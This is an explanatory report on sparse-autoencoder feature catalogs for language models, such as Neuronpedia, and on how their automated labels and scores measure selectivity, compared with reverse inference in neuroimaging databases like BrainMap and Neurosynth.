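# Feature activation catalogs for language models and the automated scoring of explanations

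## Neurons, features and inference from activity to process

A feature activation catalog stores the texts that activated a language model's internal units. These units are either the model's own neurons or "features", which a second, smaller network extracts from the neurons' activity. For each unit, the catalog usually also includes summary statistics and a short label, such as "Arabic script", that describes what the unit responds to. A single model can have a million features, too many for people to label by hand, so a language model writes the labels. Another language model often scores them, for example by using each label to pick out the passages that activated the unit.

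People consult a catalog to infer what a model is doing from which features are active. If the "harmful requests" feature is active, for example, they conclude that the model is processing a harmful request. This inference can be wrong if the feature is also active on a good deal of other text. How far do the scores measure selectivity, the factor by which a feature's activity should raise the odds that a particular process is under way? Neuroscientists have built databases to answer the same question about brain regions. How do the catalogs and their scores compare with that standard?

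### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs at one token. A neuron or feature is active when its activation exceeds zero, or another threshold that the researchers state. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an illustrated introduction from Google, instead uses "activation" for the output of a whole layer.

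Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes catalogs harder to read. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a small model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Someone who knows only that this neuron is active cannot tell which of the four kinds of text the model is processing.

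The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets its own combination of neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features. This works as long as few features are present at once, because features that share neurons then seldom interfere with each other. A passage is rarely in two languages, so language features can share neurons with little interference. When Bricken and colleagues looked for the neuron whose activity best tracked Arabic script, they found one that responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part.

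Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to more than one kind of text. The same paper gives a toy case with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron is active only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes A with B, even though nothing here is in superposition.

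### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands or millions. Let x be the list of activations in a layer at one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a list f of feature activations:

f = ReLU(Ex + c)

Here E is a matrix of weights, c is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list f is normally much longer than x, and nearly all of its entries are zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original activity:

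x̂ = Df + b

Each column of the matrix D is a direction that belongs to one feature. The rebuilt activity x̂ is therefore the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a fixed offset b. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total activation of the features, weighted by the constant λ. Neither term measures what the features mean. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that whether the features match some structure in the model is a separate question.

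Still, SAEs can find features that are hard to see in individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of activity from 512 neurons. In a run with 4,096 features, one feature responds to Arabic script. When they searched the 20 texts that activated each neuron most strongly, they found only one Arabic example, for one neuron.

SAEs enforce sparsity in different ways, which affects what "active" means. An L1 penalty makes activations rarer but also shrinks them. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can be set to zero just because k others are stronger. In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature has its own threshold, learned along with the weights, and the number of active features varies from token to token around a target. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*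 (2026) uses an SAE with a target of 50 from Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope is a public set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma models. Under any of these rules, each feature is rarely active. One Gemma Scope SAE has about 16,000 features, of which 59 are active at a typical token, so the average feature is active at fewer than one token in 250.

Neurons are parts of the model, while features are approximations that depend, sometimes severely, on the SAE's settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on synthetic data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when k was 20 and 23.4% when k was 50. For a real language model, there is no list of known features to check an SAE against.

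Training for sparsity can also make a feature that seems to track one property miss some tokens that have it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines a feature in the 16,000-feature SAE above that is active on most tokens beginning with S but inactive on "short". A second feature, specific to variants of that word, is active there and also carries the first-letter information, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. When the researchers set the second feature to zero, the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" dropped sharply. A feature's inactivity is therefore not evidence enough to conclude that the information it usually carries is absent.

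### Reverse inference

A typical brain-imaging experiment gives people a task that engages some mental process and records which brain regions become active. Reverse inference is the step from activity in a region to the conclusion that a particular process is under way. The term also fits inferring a process in a language model from an active feature. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the neuroscientist Poldrack pointed out that reverse inference is not deductively valid, because even if the process always activates the region, other processes may activate it too. He concluded that the strength of a reverse inference has to be worked out case by case, not that the method is worthless.

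*Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, by Calzavarini and Cevolani, quotes an example from the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni. If a difficult working-memory task activates a certain part of the prefrontal cortex 80% of the time, activity there does not imply an 80% chance that the person is using working memory. Recognising emotions or feeling pain might activate the same area about as often, and the activity would then give no reason to prefer working memory to either.

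Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and in terms of odds the rule reads:

P(process | active) / P(no process | active) = [P(active | process) / P(active | no process)] × [P(process) / P(no process)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of the process once the activity is known. The last bracket is the prior odds, the odds before the activity is known. The factor that multiplies the prior odds is the selectivity. In Yarkoni's example, if every alternative activates the area as often as working memory does, the selectivity is 1 and the odds do not change.

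Poldrack illustrates the rule with rain and clouds. Rain falls on 20% of days, clouds appear on 30%, and every rainy day is cloudy. So 10% of days are cloudy but dry, which is one in eight dry days. The selectivity of clouds for rain is the probability of clouds on a rainy day (1) divided by the probability on a dry day (0.125), or 8. Multiplying the prior odds of rain, 1 to 4, by 8 gives posterior odds of 2 to 1. The probability of rain on a cloudy day is therefore 0.67, and a third of cloudy days are dry.

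Statisticians call the ratio of posterior to prior odds the Bayes factor. For a simple active-or-inactive observation, it equals the selectivity. Poldrack cites a convention under which a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. Poldrack describes selectivity slightly differently from the definition used here, as activation during the process relative to activation overall. For clouds, that ratio is 1 divided by 0.3, or about 3.3. Multiplying the prior probability by this ratio gives the same posterior probability, 0.67, as multiplying the prior odds by 8.

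### A worked example

The same arithmetic applies to a feature and its label. Suppose a hypothetical feature is active in 1,000 of 1,000,000 contexts (short stretches of text), its label applies in 5,000, and both hold in 800. Then the feature is active without the label applying in 200 contexts, the label applies without the feature being active in 4,200, and neither holds in 994,800.

| | Label applies | Label does not apply | Total |
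|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive | 4,200 | 994,800 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Four quantities follow:

- Recall of the label, P(label applies | feature active), is 800 / 1,000 = 0.80.
- Precision of the label, P(feature active | label applies), is 800 / 5,000 = 0.16.
- The label's base rate, its frequency in the whole corpus, is 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.005.
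- Selectivity is 0.16 divided by 200 / 995,000, the rate at which the feature is active where the label does not apply. The result is about 796.

The prior odds that the label applies are 5,000 to 995,000, or 1 to 199. Multiplying by 796 gives posterior odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. This equals the recall of the label because that recall is the posterior probability sought in reverse inference, with the prior taken from the corpus. Applying the feature to text where the labelled property is rarer or more common requires a different prior and gives a different posterior.

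Recall alone does not determine selectivity. A label that fits half of all contexts could also reach a recall of 0.80, but the selectivity would then be 4. Low precision does not necessarily weaken the inference. The invented feature is inactive in 84% of the contexts that fit its label, but it is still strong evidence when it is active. Its inactivity provides almost no information, since the label applies in 0.42% of the contexts where the feature is inactive, against 0.5% overall.

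The invented numbers are plausible. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens of the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature is active, which gives a selectivity of about 3,300. The Arabic share also rises with activation strength, from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. Weak activation multiplies the prior odds of Arabic script by about 260, and strong activation multiplies them by tens of thousands. A selectivity figure is therefore hard to interpret without its activation threshold.

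Papers differ in which quantity they call recall and which they call precision. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define them as above because they treat the label as the predictor and the unit's activity as the truth to predict. Other papers treat the feature as the predictor and the property of the text as the truth, which swaps the two names. Chanin and colleagues follow this second convention, so the first-letter features they describe as having high precision and low recall have high recall and low precision as defined above. Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" for the share of activating contexts that fit the label and "sensitivity" for the share of fitting contexts that activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure a similar "feature sensitivity" without using a label. They have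 a language model write new texts that resemble a feature's activating examples, and count how often the feature is active on them. From here on, this report uses recall and precision as defined in the list above, regardless of the terms a paper uses.

Reverse inference is about a process inside the model, but the table's columns sort contexts by a property of the text. The 0.80 in the example is therefore the probability of a process only if that process occurs in every context that fits the label and in no others, an assumption the arithmetic cannot check. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against conflating text properties with model processes. They cite evidence that models encode linguistic properties their training task does not require, so information can be present in a model's activity without being used to compute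 its output.

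## How neuroscience databases estimate selectivity

To estimate how selective a brain region is, researchers need experiments that involve the process of interest and experiments that don't. A single imaging study compares only a few tasks, so neuroscientists pool results from thousands of published studies in databases such as BrainMap and Neurosynth.

Researchers have often inferred a mental process from activity in a brain region without estimating how selective the region is for that process. Poldrack cites a team that scanned rats and concluded that suckling pups is more rewarding than cocaine, because suckling produced more activity in the striatum, a region that other studies had linked to reward. In the talk *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack quotes a claim, based on activity in the insula, that voters who disliked the politician John Edwards felt disgust at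 his picture.

### Broca's area in BrainMap

BrainMap records where published experiments found brain activity, with a code for the kind of mental process each experiment engaged. Poldrack used it in 2006 to test the inference from activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, to language processing. In September 2005 the database held 3,222 experimental comparisons (one task set against another) from 749 papers. Poldrack marked out a cube 20 mm wide, centred on a point that an earlier study had found active while people processed both the sounds and the meanings of words. He then counted the comparisons with activity inside the cube:

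| | Language | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 | 365 |
| Region inactive | 703 | 2,154 | 2,857 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 | 3,222 |

The region was active in 19.1% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others. The selectivity is the ratio of these rates, 2.26, which Poldrack rounds to 2.3. A ratio of this size is weak evidence by the convention he cites. Activity in the region raises the probability that a comparison involves language from a prior of 0.5 to 0.69.

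A prior of 0.5 is generous because, as Poldrack notes, people mostly use reverse inference to look for processes that the task does not directly manipulate, and these have fairly low priors. A prior of 0.1 would give a posterior of only 0.20. In the database itself, language accounts for 27% of all comparisons and slightly less than half (45%) of those that activated the region.

The size of the region also matters. When Poldrack repeated the count with cubes of different widths, the Bayes factor was 4.5 at 4 mm, 2.4 at 12 mm and 1.7 at 40 mm. Researchers often equate Broca's area with about 20,100 cubic millimetres of cortex, the volume of a cube 27 mm wide, so the typical claim about it probably has a selectivity of around 2. The figure for the smallest cube needs some caution because fewer comparisons fall inside a small cube, which makes the estimate noisier, and because Poldrack had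 centred every cube on a point already known to respond to language.

Poldrack thought the most important limitation was BrainMap's vocabulary. Its codes divide language into orthography, phonology, semantics, speech and syntax, and they divide memory into explicit, implicit and working memory. Cognitive psychologists draw much finer distinctions in their theories, and nobody can estimate a region's selectivity for a process that the database has no code for.

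### How Neurosynth works

Someone who builds a database by hand has to copy the coordinates out of each paper and decide what the paper is about. This is slow and invites mistakes, and the literature grew quickly. Nichols, in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*, counts 2 papers using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow, in 1993 and 2,446 in 2010. His slides present the 2011 paper of the same title, in which Yarkoni, Poldrack, Nichols, Van Essen and Wager introduced Neurosynth. It automates both jobs:

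1. A program extracts the coordinates of reported activity from the web version of each article. The first version of the database had 100,953 coordinates from 3,489 articles in 17 journals.
2. The program counts the words in each article. A study counts as having a term, such as "pain", if the term makes up more than one in every 1,000 words.
3. The program divides the brain into small cells called voxels. A study counts as activating a voxel if it reports a coordinate within 10 mm.
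4. For each term and voxel, the program compares studies that have the term with studies that lack it. This gives P(active | term), P(active | no term) and a test of whether the two differ.
5. Bayes' rule turns these rates into P(term | active), the probability that a study has the term given that it activated the voxel.

Neurosynth sets the prior probability of every term to 0.5, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The posterior odds therefore equal s, which is P(active | term) divided by P(active | no term), and P(term | active) is s / (s + 1). A value of 0.80 on a Neurosynth map means that s is 4. A value of 0.50 means that s is 1, so the activity is not evidence for or against the term. The ratio s has the same form as selectivity, but it uses a word in an article as a proxy for a process in a brain.

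Nichols also describes two simplifications in the program. It adds one invented "hit" and one invented "miss" to its counts so that rare terms don't produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. It also treats voxels as independent when it predicts a term from a whole-brain pattern, although neighbouring voxels clearly are not.

The 2011 paper showed that P(active | term) and P(term | active) can be highest in different brain regions. The strongest activity in pain studies was towards the front of the insula and the cingulate cortex, but the activity that best predicted the word "pain" was further back. Some regions were active in only a modest share of a term's studies but were quite specific to that term. For working memory, the most selective regions were the anterior prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex. When the program used only coordinates to distinguish between pairs of terms, "pain"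 was the most distinctive term, while "attention" and "interference" were very similar.

The Neurosynth database had grown to 507,891 activations from 14,371 studies, with 1,334 terms, by December 2022. These figures come from *Heart failure decouples the precuneus in interaction with social cognition*, which uses Neurosynth to link brain networks to social and executive functions.

### The dispute over the anterior cingulate

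The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, above the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. So many tasks activate it that researchers have long disputed its function. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, tried to settle the question with the 10,903 studies then in Neurosynth. They examined 21 terms related to pain, executive control, conflict between responses, and salience (how much something stands out). Studies with any of these terms reported activation in at least part of the dACC. On the reverse-inference maps, however, the three pain terms covered most of the region and the others almost none of it.

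Lieberman and Eisenberger then compared "pain" with "executive", "conflict" and "salience" at eight evenly spaced points. They used z-scores, which measure the size of an association in units of the variation expected by chance. "Pain" passed their threshold of 3.1 at seven points, "conflict" at one, and the other two terms at none. At six of the eight points, "pain" had the highest z-score of any psychological term in the database. They concluded that pain is the best single account of what the region does.

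They also found that the 2011 paper had placed its "dACC" in the neighbouring supplementary motor area, so the paper's conclusion that the dACC was not diagnostic of pain, emotion or cognitive control was based on the wrong region. Yarkoni, who built Neurosynth, conceded the mistake and added that Lieberman and Eisenberger's own influential 2003 paper on social exclusion had made a similar one.

Yarkoni (2015) did not give way on the main claim. In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, he objected that a z-score measures how strong the evidence for an association is, not how strong the association is. A drug trial with 3,000 patients can produce a higher z-score than a psychotherapy trial with 100, even if the therapy works better. Many fMRI studies concern pain, so high z-scores for pain are unsurprising.

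*Still not selective* (Yarkoni, 2015) gives an example in which one term has a probability of 0.65 across 1,000 studies and another has 0.80 across 100. Testing these probabilities against 0.5 gives z-scores of 9.5 and 5.9. Lieberman and Eisenberger compared terms by subtracting one z-score from the other and dividing by √2, which here gives 2.5 in favour of the weaker association. That passes the usual cut-off of 1.96 but not the stricter 3.1 that they required. If the first term had 2,000 studies, the result would be 5.3, which passes both.

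Ranking the terms by probability gave a different result. At one point in the dACC, the top terms were "experiencing" (86%), "pain" (82%) and "empathic" (81%). With the prior of 0.5, these probabilities correspond to selectivities of about 6.1, 4.6 and 4.3. At another point, "aversive" and "anxiety disorders" were highest at 79%, and "pain" was considerably lower.

Lieberman and Eisenberger answered that they wanted to know whether evidence had accumulated for inferring pain from dACC activity, and had never set out to compare effect sizes. They also distrusted rankings by probability, since a coin that lands heads twice in two tosses has an estimated 100% chance of heads, and that estimate should not be compared with one from 10,000 tosses. This is a fair warning about rare terms, and Yarkoni accepted that estimates for them vary more. But comparing z-scores does not remove the problem,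 because a z-score depends on both the size of an effect and the number of studies. Yarkoni recommended a test that compares the rates directly and allows for the uncertainty in each.

Neurosynth can compare two terms using only the studies that have exactly one of them. In these comparisons, pain studies reported dACC activation more often than studies of emotion or touch, but did not differ clearly from studies of salience, fear or autonomic control (the regulation of heart rate and similar functions). Each comparison uses only a few hundred studies, so it could easily miss a real difference. Lieberman and Eisenberger objected that the method also discards typical cases when two processes usually occur together, just as comparing depressed people without anxiety to anxious people without depression would leave out most patients.

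Lieberman and Eisenberger said they had used "selective" in a weak sense, meaning that pain activates the dACC more reliably than the other terms of interest do. Yarkoni replied that, under this definition, a region could be selective for fear in one paper, reward in a second and pain in a third, as long as each paper left out the other two. He proposed that a selective region should have a robust association with one function and a negligible association with every other readily available candidate. Neurosynth offered more than 3,000 terms at the time, and fear, reward and autonomic control all had clear associations with parts of the dACC.

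Lieberman and Eisenberger saw no conflict between those processes and pain. They placed fear and pain in one family of responses to distress, and suggested that fear is linked to the dACC largely because researchers often induce it with electric shocks. Yarkoni pointed out that the argument works equally well in reverse, since pain is frightening. Researchers can't use word counts to decide between these explanations. They would need experiments that produce each without the other.

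Finally, Yarkoni asked what someone could infer about a particular study from activity in the dACC. The word "pain" appears in about 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth. With that as the prior, the probability of "pain" given activity was 10% or less in most of the dACC, and it peaked at 15 to 20% in the posterior insula. "Motor", which appears in about 18% of studies, was more probable than "pain" throughout the dACC, even though "pain" had the higher z-scores in most of it. Yarkoni concluded that "motor" would be the better guess, which is true, but mainly because motor studies are common. If the probability of "motor" given activity were also 18%, the activity would be no evidence for "motor".

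*Pain in the ACC?*, a letter by Wager, Atlas, Poldrack, Yarkoni and six colleagues, examines a point in the brain that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found highly selective for pain. The researchers identified 647 studies with activity within 8 mm of that point and sorted the first 240 by hand, using titles and abstracts. Of those 240, 12% were about pain, half were about cognition, and 20% were about social or emotional processes.

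These figures are strong evidence against inferring pain whenever the region is active, but weaker evidence about selectivity, because Wager and colleagues did not sort the studies in which the region was inactive. If about 3.5% of all studies concern pain, a share of 12% means that activity multiplies the odds of pain by almost 4. This estimate is rough because it compares hand-sorted topics with word counts, but it agrees fairly well with the figure of about 80% on Neurosynth's own maps. In *Reply to Wager et al*, Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) therefore argued for adjusting effects for hit rates and calculating posterior probabilities with "fair priors".

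By Poldrack's convention, activity near that point is probably moderate evidence for pain, but pain remains unlikely in any given study. Whether the region should be called "selective" for pain depends on how pain compares with the alternatives, and the evidence for several of them is about as strong. Both sides agreed that conflict, salience and executive control do not adequately explain what the dACC does.

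### What a selectivity database needs

The two databases and the dispute suggest four things that a database must contain before anyone can use it to estimate selectivity, whether its units are brain regions or the features of a language model:

- **Contexts with and without the process.** The contexts must include ones in which the unit stayed inactive. Poldrack could calculate a Bayes factor for Broca's area because BrainMap supplied all four cells of his table. A collection of contexts that activated a unit, such as the 240 studies that Wager and colleagues sorted, supplies only the top row.
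- **Base rates.** The frequency of the process sets the prior, and without it a selectivity of 4 could mean a probability of 80% or of 4%. The frequency of activity matters too, because a region that is active in most studies cannot have a high selectivity for anything.
- **Rival processes.** The contexts without the process must include the other processes that might activate the unit, some of them in isolation.
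- **A vocabulary of processes.** Every context needs a code for the processes that occur in it, at the level of detail at which people want to draw conclusions.

The need for rivals follows from the definition of selectivity. Its denominator, the rate of activity when the process is absent, is an average over everything else in the database:

P(active | process absent) = Σ P(active | rival k) × (share of rival k among contexts without the process)

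Suppose a region is active in 20% of pain studies, 20% of fear studies and 5% of memory studies. If all the studies without pain concern memory, the region's selectivity for pain is 20 / 5, or 4. If a tenth of them concern fear instead, it is 3.1, and if half do, it is 1.6. The region responds in the same way in each case. An estimate of a unit's selectivity therefore depends on the mix of contexts used to calculate it, and applies elsewhere only if the mix is similar.

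### Biases, terms and priors

Neither BrainMap nor Neurosynth meets all these needs, partly because both consist of what researchers chose to study and publish. As Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledge, researchers who expect activity in a region are more likely to report it. If this made pain researchers a quarter more likely to report the dACC and didn't affect other researchers' reports, the region's estimated selectivity for pain would rise by a quarter.

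Yarkoni thinks this concern is legitimate but overstated. He worries more that some experiments elicit the process they study more strongly than others. A device attached to the skin reliably causes pain, whereas pictures meant to evoke disgust or fear usually have mild effects. A region that plays the same role in pain and emotion would then appear selective for pain. In Neurosynth, pain produces more activity than almost any other term across much of the brain, which is hard to explain as real selectivity in so many regions. Lieberman and Eisenberger countered that tasks involving conflict are also easy to run, and that researchers can ethically cause only mild pain. Neither side had data on how strongly the experiments engaged the processes they studied.

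Neurosynth's terms are a poor measure of the mental processes that articles study. It counts a word however the article uses it, so a paper that often discusses pain but studies something else counts as a pain study. Words such as "salience" also have several meanings. The program treats a table of decreases in activity like a table of increases. In 2015, its vocabulary also lacked "hunger", "thirst" and "breathlessness". Lieberman and Eisenberger had proposed that the dACC monitors threats to survival in general, but for these three processes they could show only that the region was active. This is the forward inference that they warn against in their paper.

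One solution is to replace single words with topics, which are weighted groups of related words. Neurosynth has two pain topics. The dACC appears on the map for the topic centred on words such as "painful", "chronic" and "noxious", but not on the map for the one centred on touch and bodily sensation. Lieberman and Eisenberger take this to support the view that the region handles the distress of pain rather than its location or intensity. A topic is still a pattern of word use, but it can separate aspects of a process that a single word combines.

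A more ambitious fix is to agree first on what the processes are. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) describe efforts to build an ontology for cognitive neuroscience, a formal description of the field's concepts and how they relate. One such resource, the Cognitive Atlas, has 895 terms. *NeuroQuery, comprehensive meta-analysis of human brain mapping* reports that Neurosynth's vocabulary includes only 14% of them, and introduces a later system, NeuroQuery, that includes 68%. NeuroQuery also has a different purpose, which is to predict where in the brain studies on a given question would report activity, with the question expressed in words. This extends coverage to rare and new combinations of terms, but predicting activity from a process is forward inference, and estimating selectivity requires the same prediction for rival processes.

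Other decoders use the whole brain instead of one region, in line with Poldrack's suggestion that a network of regions may be more selective than any of its parts. *Multi-modal brain data exploration software for imaging transcriptomics* describes Neurosynth's image decoder, which takes a researcher's own brain map and returns the terms associated with it. These terms can suggest hypotheses, but they don't give the probability that a particular process occurred. Classifiers trained on a single experiment can avoid the problem of terms, because the experimenter knows which task each person was doing. But as Lieberman and Eisenberger note, such classifiers compare a limited range of processes. One that separates painful from painless trials can't show whether working memory would produce the same pattern.

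None of these methods supplies the prior. Yarkoni and his colleagues chose 0.5 for every term because the real frequencies vary so much that common terms would otherwise dominate every map. This makes terms easy to compare, but readers can easily misinterpret the resulting percentages. A value of 82% for pain falls to 14% if the prior is 3.5%, and to 4% if the prior is 1%. A word's frequency in the literature is not a reliable prior either. Yarkoni points out that pain could be ten times as common in people's lives as it is in fMRI studies.

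Poldrack recommends raising the prior through the choice of task or evidence from behaviour. He gives the example of Greene and colleagues, who scanned people considering moral dilemmas. They inferred from several active regions that dilemmas involving direct personal harm engaged emotion. They also found that people took longer to judge a harmful act appropriate than inappropriate when the harm was personal, and that the pattern reversed when it was impersonal. They interpreted the delay as a sign of emotional conflict, which gave them a reason, independent of any brain region's selectivity, to expect emotion.

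## How an activation catalog is built and what it records

Someone building a catalog for a language model can easily run the model on any text and record every feature's activation at every token, including tokens where the feature is inactive. Neuroscientists, by contrast, have to work with the experiments that other people ran and chose to report. But catalogs keep only a small part of the activation data, mostly passages in which a feature was strongly active.

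### From corpus to web page

Many public catalogs are on Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature. Its setup guide, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, explains how to make pages for a new SAE with a program called SAEDashboard. Decode Research, an organisation that supports Neuronpedia, adapted *SAEDashboard* (2024) from a tool by Callum McDougall in order to reproduce the feature pages that Anthropic had published. The process has seven steps:

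1. The builder chooses a corpus. The guide recommends the model's own training data. If these aren't public, the builder needs a substitute such as the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books, code and academic papers.
2. A program cuts the corpus into passages of equal length, called prompts. The guide's example uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in all.
3. The model processes each prompt, and the SAE turns the layer's activity at each token into feature activations. The program handles 128 features at a time and takes between half an hour and a few hours for a whole SAE.
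4. For each feature, the program keeps the passages with the strongest activations. Some catalogs add samples from lower parts of the activation range. Stanford NLP Group's *Concept* page, for instance, has passages under headings such as "Subsample Interval 2".
5. The program divides the number of tokens at which the feature is active by the total number of tokens. The result is the feature's activation frequency, which Neuronpedia calls "activations density".
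6. The program lists the output tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most.
7. An explainer writes a label, usually from the passages with the strongest activations, and the builder uploads the results.

The list of promoted tokens depends only on the weights of the model and the SAE, not on the corpus. To predict the next token, a model compares its final internal state with a vector uₜ for each token t in its vocabulary. If d is the feature's direction (its column of the decoder matrix D), each unit of activation changes the score of token t by

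uₜ · d

Promoted tokens have the largest values, and suppressed tokens have the most negative. The calculation leaves out what later layers do with the feature's output, so it is probably more reliable for features near the end of the model.

The amount and kind of text behind a page vary a good deal:

| Neuronpedia page | Corpus | Prompts | Tokens per prompt | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
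| GPT-2 Small | OpenWebText (web pages) | 24,576 | 128 | 3.1 million |
| Llama Scope | SlimPajama (mixed) | 24,576 | 128 | 3.1 million |
| Pythia 70M | The Pile (mixed) | 32,768 | 128 | 4.2 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | The Pile (mixed) | 36,864 | 128 | 4.7 million |
| Gemma 3 27B | LMSYS and OASST1 (chats) | 238,145 | 512 | 121.9 million |

Catalogs for larger models are not always built from more text. Neuronpedia's page for a feature of Llama 3.3 70B uses only 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens in total.

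A passage of 128 tokens is roughly 100 words. The Llama Scope and Gemma 2 SAEs in the table have a context size of 1,024 tokens, eight times as long. If one of their features depends on text several paragraphs back, it may never activate in the passages used for its page.

### A feature for "density"

Feature 6548 in layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, is an example of what Neuronpedia records. It belongs to a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features. On average, about 78 of them are active at each token. Three language models have labelled feature 6548. GPT-4o mini wrote "references to density in various contexts", Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "density", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "density of things".

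The promoted tokens mostly fit these labels. Five of the top ten are forms of "density", and three are forms of "pack", which is related in meaning. The other two, "Denny" and "denso", only resemble "density" in spelling. The most suppressed tokens include "reaper", "Copernicus" and "Pipes", which have no obvious connection with density.

The feature's activation frequency is 0.384%, slightly below the SAE's average of 78 / 16,384, or 0.48%. It is active at about 18,000 of the 4.7 million tokens, or one in 260, which is a lot for a feature about one word. If "density" made up one in every 5,000 tokens, probably a generous guess for general text, it could account for at most about 5% of the feature's active tokens. The label "density", read literally, would then have a recall of about 0.05 or less, even if it fitted all the strongest examples. The two broader labels could also cover the words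 around a mention of density, so their recall may be much higher, but the activation frequency is not enough to estimate how much.

Other pages are harder to interpret. A feature of Gemma 2 27B has three very different labels on Neuronpedia: the token "Gibbs", the symbol "%%", and the list "Gibbs Free, bioaccumulation kinetics, Sweet Sixteen, Customer Reviews". The list looks like a set of phrases from separate passages rather than a property they share. The method that produced it, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the explainer only the 24 tokens around each strongest activation. The feature is active on 0.013% of tokens, or about 400 tokens, and none of its labels has a score.

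A frequently active feature can be just as hard to label. One in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B is active at 2.1% of tokens, or about 100,000 tokens. Its labels on Neuronpedia are "sequences of code or structured formatting elements", "Tokens preceding numbers and abbreviations" and "numbers and separators". These overlap, but a researcher counting the contexts that fit each one would get different totals. The tokens the feature promotes are little help, since they are mostly common words such as "and", "to" and "for".

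### The main catalogs

In 2023, OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, along with a tool for browsing them. GPT-4 wrote the labels and scored each one by using it to predict the neuron's activity. The vast majority of labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8, which according to OpenAI means that the label accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity.

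OpenAI acknowledged that the catalog's labels describe the text on which a neuron is active but not what the neuron does with it. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops could be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or counting sentences. OpenAI also warned that even a label with a high score might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation.

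Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It combined OpenAI's data and code with data from Neuroscope, an earlier catalog by Neel Nanda (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Its creator, Johnny Lin, turned labelling into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players wrote more than 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game served only one narrow research question, and in early 2024 Lin closed it to concentrate on tools for researchers, many of whom were by then training SAEs.

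When Lin made the code and data public in March 2025, the catalog covered 11 models. It took up over four terabytes and held more than 60 million features and other units, 50 million labels and 3 billion activation records, or about 50 records per unit. The density feature alone is active at about 18,000 tokens, so the catalog keeps only a small fraction of the activations.

By the autumn of 2026, Neuronpedia listed 40 models, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and more than five terabytes of data. Other organisations trained most of the SAEs it hosts. Google DeepMind contributed Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, contributed Llama Scope, a set of 256 SAEs for the layers and sublayers of Llama 3.1 8B. Alibaba, OpenAI and the AI company Goodfire have also contributed.

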